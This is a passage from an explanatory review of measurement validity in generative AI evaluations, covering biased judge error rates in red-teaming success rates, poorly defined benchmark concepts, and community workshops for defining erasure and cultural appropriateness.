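When testers count attempts in the same way, the judge's errors can still create a false difference. Let α be the true success rate. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that the judge wrongly counts as successes. On average,

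measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both misbehave half the time. The judge correctly labels 80 percent of each system's responses, yet the measured rates of misbehavior are 46 and 60 percent. Those figures imply the following error rates for the judge.

| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate (α) | 50% | 50% |
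| Judge's true positive rate | 76% | 90% |
| Judge's false positive rate | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| **Measured success rate** | **46%** | **60%** |

The judge misses more real successes on system X and raises more false alarms on system Y, so Y looks less safe. More attempts would not help, because they reduce random variation and leave the judge's bias in place. Rearranging the formula does help:

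α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives 50 percent for both systems. To use it, testers need the judge's error rates for each system separately, which Chouldechova and colleagues say studies rarely report. To estimate those rates, people have to label a sample of each system's responses by hand, and they need an explicit definition of misbehavior to label consistently.

There is some evidence that judges err unevenly. Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues found that their judges often misclassified a safe behavior of Anthropic's Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely made that mistake with other models. They also found that a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24 percent for Claude Haiku and 40 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64 and 36 percent, reversing the order. If both judges had applied one explicit definition of misbehavior, the fault would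 have to lie in how they operationalized it. But studies seldom spell out their criteria, so the two judges may also have used different definitions.

The test requests can also be at fault. Junjie Chu and colleagues wrote 160 supposedly harmful prompts, ten for each of 16 categories drawn from AI companies' usage policies. In the political activities category, they reported success rates above 80 percent on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten political prompts with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. They judged that complying would clearly break the policy for one prompt, might break it for seven and clearly would not for two.

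Many of these prompts ask whether the system can do something, such as generate policy proposals for a candidate, without supplying the details it would need. A reply that offers help and asks for more information is weak evidence of a violation. Chouldechova and colleagues did the sorting themselves, and it covers only ten prompts. Several of the borderline cases depend on what OpenAI meant by "facilitate", which is a conceptual question. Still, a high success rate on such prompts is a poor reason to call a system unsafe.

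Chouldechova and colleagues do not estimate how often such problems reverse a ranking, and their examples come from a few well-known studies. They exempt red teaming that aims only to discover whether a failure is possible, since one clear example can show that it is without measuring a failure rate.

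## Does the argument hold? Current benchmarks, objections and later tests

Wallach and colleagues argue that the concepts people want to measure in generative AI are abstract and contested, and that machine learning researchers often test for such concepts without first defining them explicitly. They also argue that separating the definition from the test would let more people take part and make validity easier to check. They conclude that the field would benefit from measuring as social scientists do, and they offer the framework as a way to start.

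Someone could accept that many current tests are poorly defined and still doubt that the proposed remedy works or is worth the effort. There is also much more evidence about current tests than about the remedy.

### How benchmarks define what they measure

StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping by language models, are the clearest cases of a missing definition. Both come with a general definition of a stereotype, but without an explanation of which observable features make a sentence stereotypical. Their crowdworkers therefore had to use their own understanding. One worker might count "most nurses are women" as a stereotype, while another might not because it is true in many countries. A score built on both workers' answers mixes two concepts, and readers cannot tell in what proportion.

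Benchmarks of mathematical reasoning are a less clear-cut case. MATH's creators wrote of "problem-solving abilities", whereas FrontierMath's had in mind AI's potential contributions to research. Wallach and colleagues grant that such benchmarks usually involve some light systematization, since their descriptions suggest whether a score reflects correct answers, correct steps or the absence of redundant steps. But they find this systematization incomplete and often mixed up with other decisions, such as where to get the problems. They also cite evidence that some scores vary with how often particular numbers appear in a system's training data, which should have nothing to do with reasoning.

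The paper's other example is regurgitation, in which a system reproduces pieces of its training data. Evaluators have to decide how long a piece must be to count. For example, a copied passage of 40 tokens (words or parts of words) would count if the minimum were 30 tokens but not if it were 50. Evaluators also have to decide whether a translation counts as near-verbatim, which attacks to try and what to do if the training data are unavailable.

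The right threshold depends on the purpose. A threshold of 50 tokens might suit a copyright dispute, but a leaked phone number is far shorter and could still violate someone's privacy. This example is weaker evidence that researchers skip the definition, because a threshold is already quite explicit. But people may cite a rate based on one threshold in a legal or policy debate where another would make more sense.

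Three examples cannot establish what a whole field does. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) looked more systematically, starting with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They used keyword searches and a language model to narrow these to 522. Then 29 experts read those articles, kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered a fixed set of questions about each.

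| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Articles that define the concept they measure | 78.2% |
| Of those definitions, share that reviewers judged contested | 47.8% |
| Articles that offer evidence of the benchmark's validity | 53.4% |
| Benchmarks that use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

The first figure is only weak evidence against the claim that researchers skip the definition. StereoSet has a definition too, and Bean and colleagues did not check whether each definition was tied closely enough to observable signs to be a systematized concept. Contested concepts appear common but far from universal in the second figure, since reviewers found the other 52.2 percent of definitions widely agreed. The last two rows support Wallach and colleagues most strongly. Almost half of the articles offered no evidence that the benchmark measures what its name suggests,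 and few tested whether differences between models could be due to chance.

These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the articles, and their average agreement was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The review stops at 2024, so it cannot show whether practice has changed since Wallach and colleagues published their framework, and it leaves out evaluations that companies do not publish.

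Bean and colleagues also use AIME, a school mathematics competition, to show how a reused test can mislead. AIME bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A language model's score on AIME would therefore not predict how it handles larger numbers, which such models have struggled with. With a clear definition of mathematical reasoning, evaluators would at least ask whether it includes arithmetic with large numbers.

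### Is the extra work worthwhile?

Wallach and colleagues respond to several objections they have heard in conversation. One is that current evaluations "kind of work" and everyone uses them. They reply that this is no longer good enough now that people use AI in so many real settings, and that a standard process would make it easier to see when two measurements are comparable. This is a good argument for improving evaluations, but it does not show that their framework would improve them.

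Wallach and colleagues think that checking an instrument against labeled data is too narrow a test, though some researchers say it is enough. With StereoSet, for example, a classifier could match the crowdworkers' labels perfectly just by reproducing their inconsistent ideas of a stereotype.

Others object that evaluating AI is not social science. Wallach and colleagues reply that people use these systems for subjective, human tasks, so measuring the systems' capabilities and effects is a new type of social science. That reply is convincing for stereotyping but less so for regurgitation, where much of the work is matching strings of text. They probably do not need to win this argument, because an explicit definition is useful for any abstract or contested concept, whether or not it belongs to social science.

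The objection about time and money is harder to dismiss. Wallach and colleagues say that researchers who lack the time or budget to consult social scientists can use the framework without them, although consulting them is probably wise when the stakes are high. They also say that anyone who already thinks about their assumptions should not find the framework "a heavy lift". Later work by Agarwal and colleagues, including Wallach, suggests otherwise. It describes systematization as cognitively demanding and resource-intensive. In their study of AI-drafted definitions, each expert spent about 15 hours just assessing three versions of one concept.

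It is also hard to know when the work is finished. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) accepts the framework but says there is little guidance on what a systematized concept should contain, how widely to consult or how much detail to include. It proposes a template for unfairness in which evaluators specify the harm or benefit at stake, which factors should morally decide who receives it and which should make no difference. In hiring, for example, skill might be a deciding factor and ethnicity an arbitrary one. Validity also competes with other goals. According to *Measurement as Bricolage*, teams may want instruments that they can extend and act on, and researchers have not yet worked out how evaluators should balance these goals with validity when human ratings are scarce.

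Wallach and colleagues accept the objection that getting the field to adopt the framework will be a lot of work, but they point out that computer scientists have gained from similar separations before. In 1964, for instance, the designers of IBM's System/360 separated the computer's logical structure from its physical construction. The comparison is only partly helpful. An engineer can test whether a machine follows its specification, and a customer can see whether the programs run. It is harder to test whether annotation guidelines follow a definition of demeaning text, and people may never agree on the definition.

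Another worry is that methods from the social sciences may not suit AI. Psychologists commonly use statistical tools called factor models to explain people's scores on many tests by a few underlying abilities. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that when factor models are applied to language models, the main "ability" they identify is often little more than a proxy for model size. This happens because larger language models do better at almost everything, and human test-takers have no equivalent of model size.

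Kearns's solution is a statistical model that represents a language model's size and ability separately and allows for measurement error. On results from a public leaderboard, its estimates of ability predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than an existing method based on size did. This supports borrowing methods from the social sciences, provided researchers check whether each method's assumptions still hold.

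*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) proposes a different priority, utility, which it argues evaluations are missing. It defines utility as how far using an AI system changes a person's ability to achieve their goals over time. An AI tutor might answer every question correctly and leave its students less able to solve problems alone, and a benchmark of its answers would not reveal this. The objection has some force, because evaluators can carefully define and measure the wrong concept. But utility is also abstract and contested. A student, a parent and a school may want different things from a tutor, so anyone measuring utility would still need to say which goals count.

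### Whose definition counts

Schaffer raises a more basic objection, that researchers favor their own meanings over those of the people they study. Mark Bevir and Asaf Kedar made a related criticism in 2008 of an earlier article by Collier and Adcock on how to choose concepts. They said the article neglected the fact that the people social scientists study "have accounts of themselves".

Adcock found this frustrating, since the article had briefly acknowledged that a definition may need to reflect those people's viewpoint. But the criticism made him notice that the 2001 article on measurement was less open to interpretive research than the earlier one. The 2001 subtitle referred to a shared standard for qualitative and quantitative research, and "qualitative" can include interpretive work. He wishes he and Collier had said then that their standard covered only statistical research and case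 studies.

This concession barely weakens the 2025 framework, because anyone who reports a rate of stereotyping is clearly measuring something. The complaint about whose meanings count is more serious. Adcock's advice to justify a definition by one's own goals works for scholars, who can each use the definition they prefer. But a company's definition of demeaning text may determine what a filter blocks for millions of users, who cannot substitute their own.

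Wallach and colleagues' answer is to involve the people affected, but how much this helps depends on who makes the final decision. In Nguyen and colleagues' workshops on the concept of erasure, the researchers kept that decision for themselves, partly because they wanted a definition that evaluators could apply at scale.

### Trying out the framework

These workshops make up one of three studies from 2026 that apply parts of the framework. Each study shares at least one author with the 2025 paper, and none compares its results with those of an evaluation designed in the usual way. The tutorial *AI Measurement as a Stakeholder-Engaged Design Practice* describes efforts to support this kind of participation as "nascent".

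Nguyen and colleagues tested Corvi and colleagues' definition of erasure in six two-hour workshops in New York with 23 people. The definition lists twelve patterns of speech, such as denying a group's suffering or treating two groups as the same. Participants described experiences from their own lives before they heard the word "erasure". They then proposed definitions and sorted sample statements before reading the researchers' definition.

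Many of their examples matched the list. One participant had identified as Taiwanese and been told "you're a Chinese guy". Other discussions showed where the definition was unclear. Participants thought that limiting an event to women was exclusion but not erasure. They changed their minds when the announcement added that trans women should make their own spaces, because this implied that trans women are not women. They also noted that the list omits failing to credit the culture that created something, as when a company sells mahjong as its own invention. Nguyen and colleagues recommend adding this form of erasure.

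Another gap would be harder to fix. The researchers described a system that keeps writing love stories about heterosexual couples when users have not stated a preference. One participant said it would be erasure if this continued after 100 prompts. Because no single story would need to contain anything objectionable, an instrument that counts patterns in each output and totals them, like the one for demeaning text, could give this system a score of zero. Evaluators who accept the participant's view would need to compare outputs with one another, so they would have to change the instrument as well as the list.

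The workshops are good evidence that outsiders without technical training can find faults in a definition. They are weaker evidence that the rest of the definition is sound, because participants who read it tended to say it looked reasonable. Most participants were aged 25 to 34, and the group leaned liberal on a politically contested subject. Nguyen and colleagues did not build an instrument, so nobody yet knows whether the suggested changes would produce better measurements.

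For *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson and colleagues held online workshops with 27 people: ten blind or partially sighted people in Britain, nine people from the Indian state of Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala. Participants discussed images of objects from their own cultures, such as a guide cane or a Kasavu saree, and the researchers turned their comments into rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no criteria. An image counts as culturally appropriate only if it meets every criterion for that object.

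The participants contributed preferences as well as facts. Braille notetakers, electronic devices for reading and writing braille, can have a standard keyboard or a braille one. Images of either would be accurate, but blind participants wanted them to show the braille version. The researchers left out criteria on which participants strongly disagreed, such as whether a guide cane may have red reflective tape. This made the lists simpler but removed some of the disagreement that a conceptual debate is supposed to reveal. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out these criteria risks reinforcing dominant views.

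They then had a researcher and an AI model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, apply the lists to 50 new images of each object. The two agreed on 78 to 88 percent of the images, depending on the object. But most of the images were inappropriate, so even a judge that rejected every image would have agreed with the researcher most of the time. The last column below shows how often.

| Object | Appropriate, according to the researcher | Appropriate, according to GPT-4o | Agreement between them | Agreement if a judge rejected every image |
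|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 44% | 84% | 60% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 20% | 82% | 92% |
| Pallanguzhi (board game) | 18% | 12% | 78% | 82% |
| Mridangam (drum) | 10% | 21% | 84% | 90% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 21% | 88% | 88% |
| Chundan Vallam (racing boat) | 0% | 17% | 83% | 100% |

A judge that rejected every image would have agreed with the researcher at least as often as GPT-4o did on five of the six objects. Such a judge would be useless for finding good images, so the comparison mainly shows that overall agreement is a poor guide to a judge's quality. GPT-4o also accepted 17 percent of the racing boat images when the researcher accepted none, which would make image generators look better than they are.

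Because the criteria were explicit, Johnson and colleagues could see where GPT-4o went wrong. It agreed with the researcher 98 percent of the time on whether a cane was white, but only 39 percent on whether braille cells had a valid arrangement. GPT-4o and the researcher used the same list of criteria, so the problem was mainly in operationalization. This is the best evidence so far that separating the steps makes validity easier to test, although a newer model might make fewer of these mistakes.

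Workshops like these would be impractical for the thousands of communities that use AI systems, which is one reason to ask whether AI could write the definitions. Johnson and colleagues had GPT-4o draft criteria for the same objects. Its criteria for the saree were close to the community's, but its criteria for the braille notetaker required a visual display, which a blind user could not read.

Agarwal and colleagues had more encouraging results with hate-based rhetoric and digital empathy. Their two experts rated the AI drafts higher than the version from the literature for how finely they divided the concept and how easily an evaluator could turn them into an instrument, though no draft scored more than 4 out of 5 on either. The literature version scored higher for traceable sources, with 4 to the AI agents' 3 for hate-based rhetoric and 5 to their 2 for digital empathy.

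Agarwal and colleagues also measured how much the rival definitions had in common. They labeled the same texts under two definitions and trained a statistical model to predict one set of labels from the other. For each label, they calculated

recoverability = 1 − (prediction loss / entropy)

Entropy is the uncertainty about a label for someone who knows only how common it is, and prediction loss estimates the uncertainty that remains after seeing the other definition's labels. A score of 1 means one set of labels fully predicts the other, and 0 means it does not help. If one definition separates hostile slurs from reclaimed ones and another calls both profanity, the second definition's labels cannot predict which slurs the first labels hostile.

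Average scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.51, so even in the best case about half of the uncertainty remained. Labeling errors would also lower the scores, and a low score does not show which definition is better. Still, the results suggest that two teams could both claim to measure digital empathy but record largely different things, which is a good reason to publish the definition along with the score.

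Agarwal and colleagues did not test whether such definitions improve annotation. Researchers could do so by giving some annotators a detailed definition and others only the words "hate-based rhetoric", then having both groups label the same texts. They could compare how often annotators within each group agree, and how well each group's labels match the judgments of people targeted by such rhetoric.
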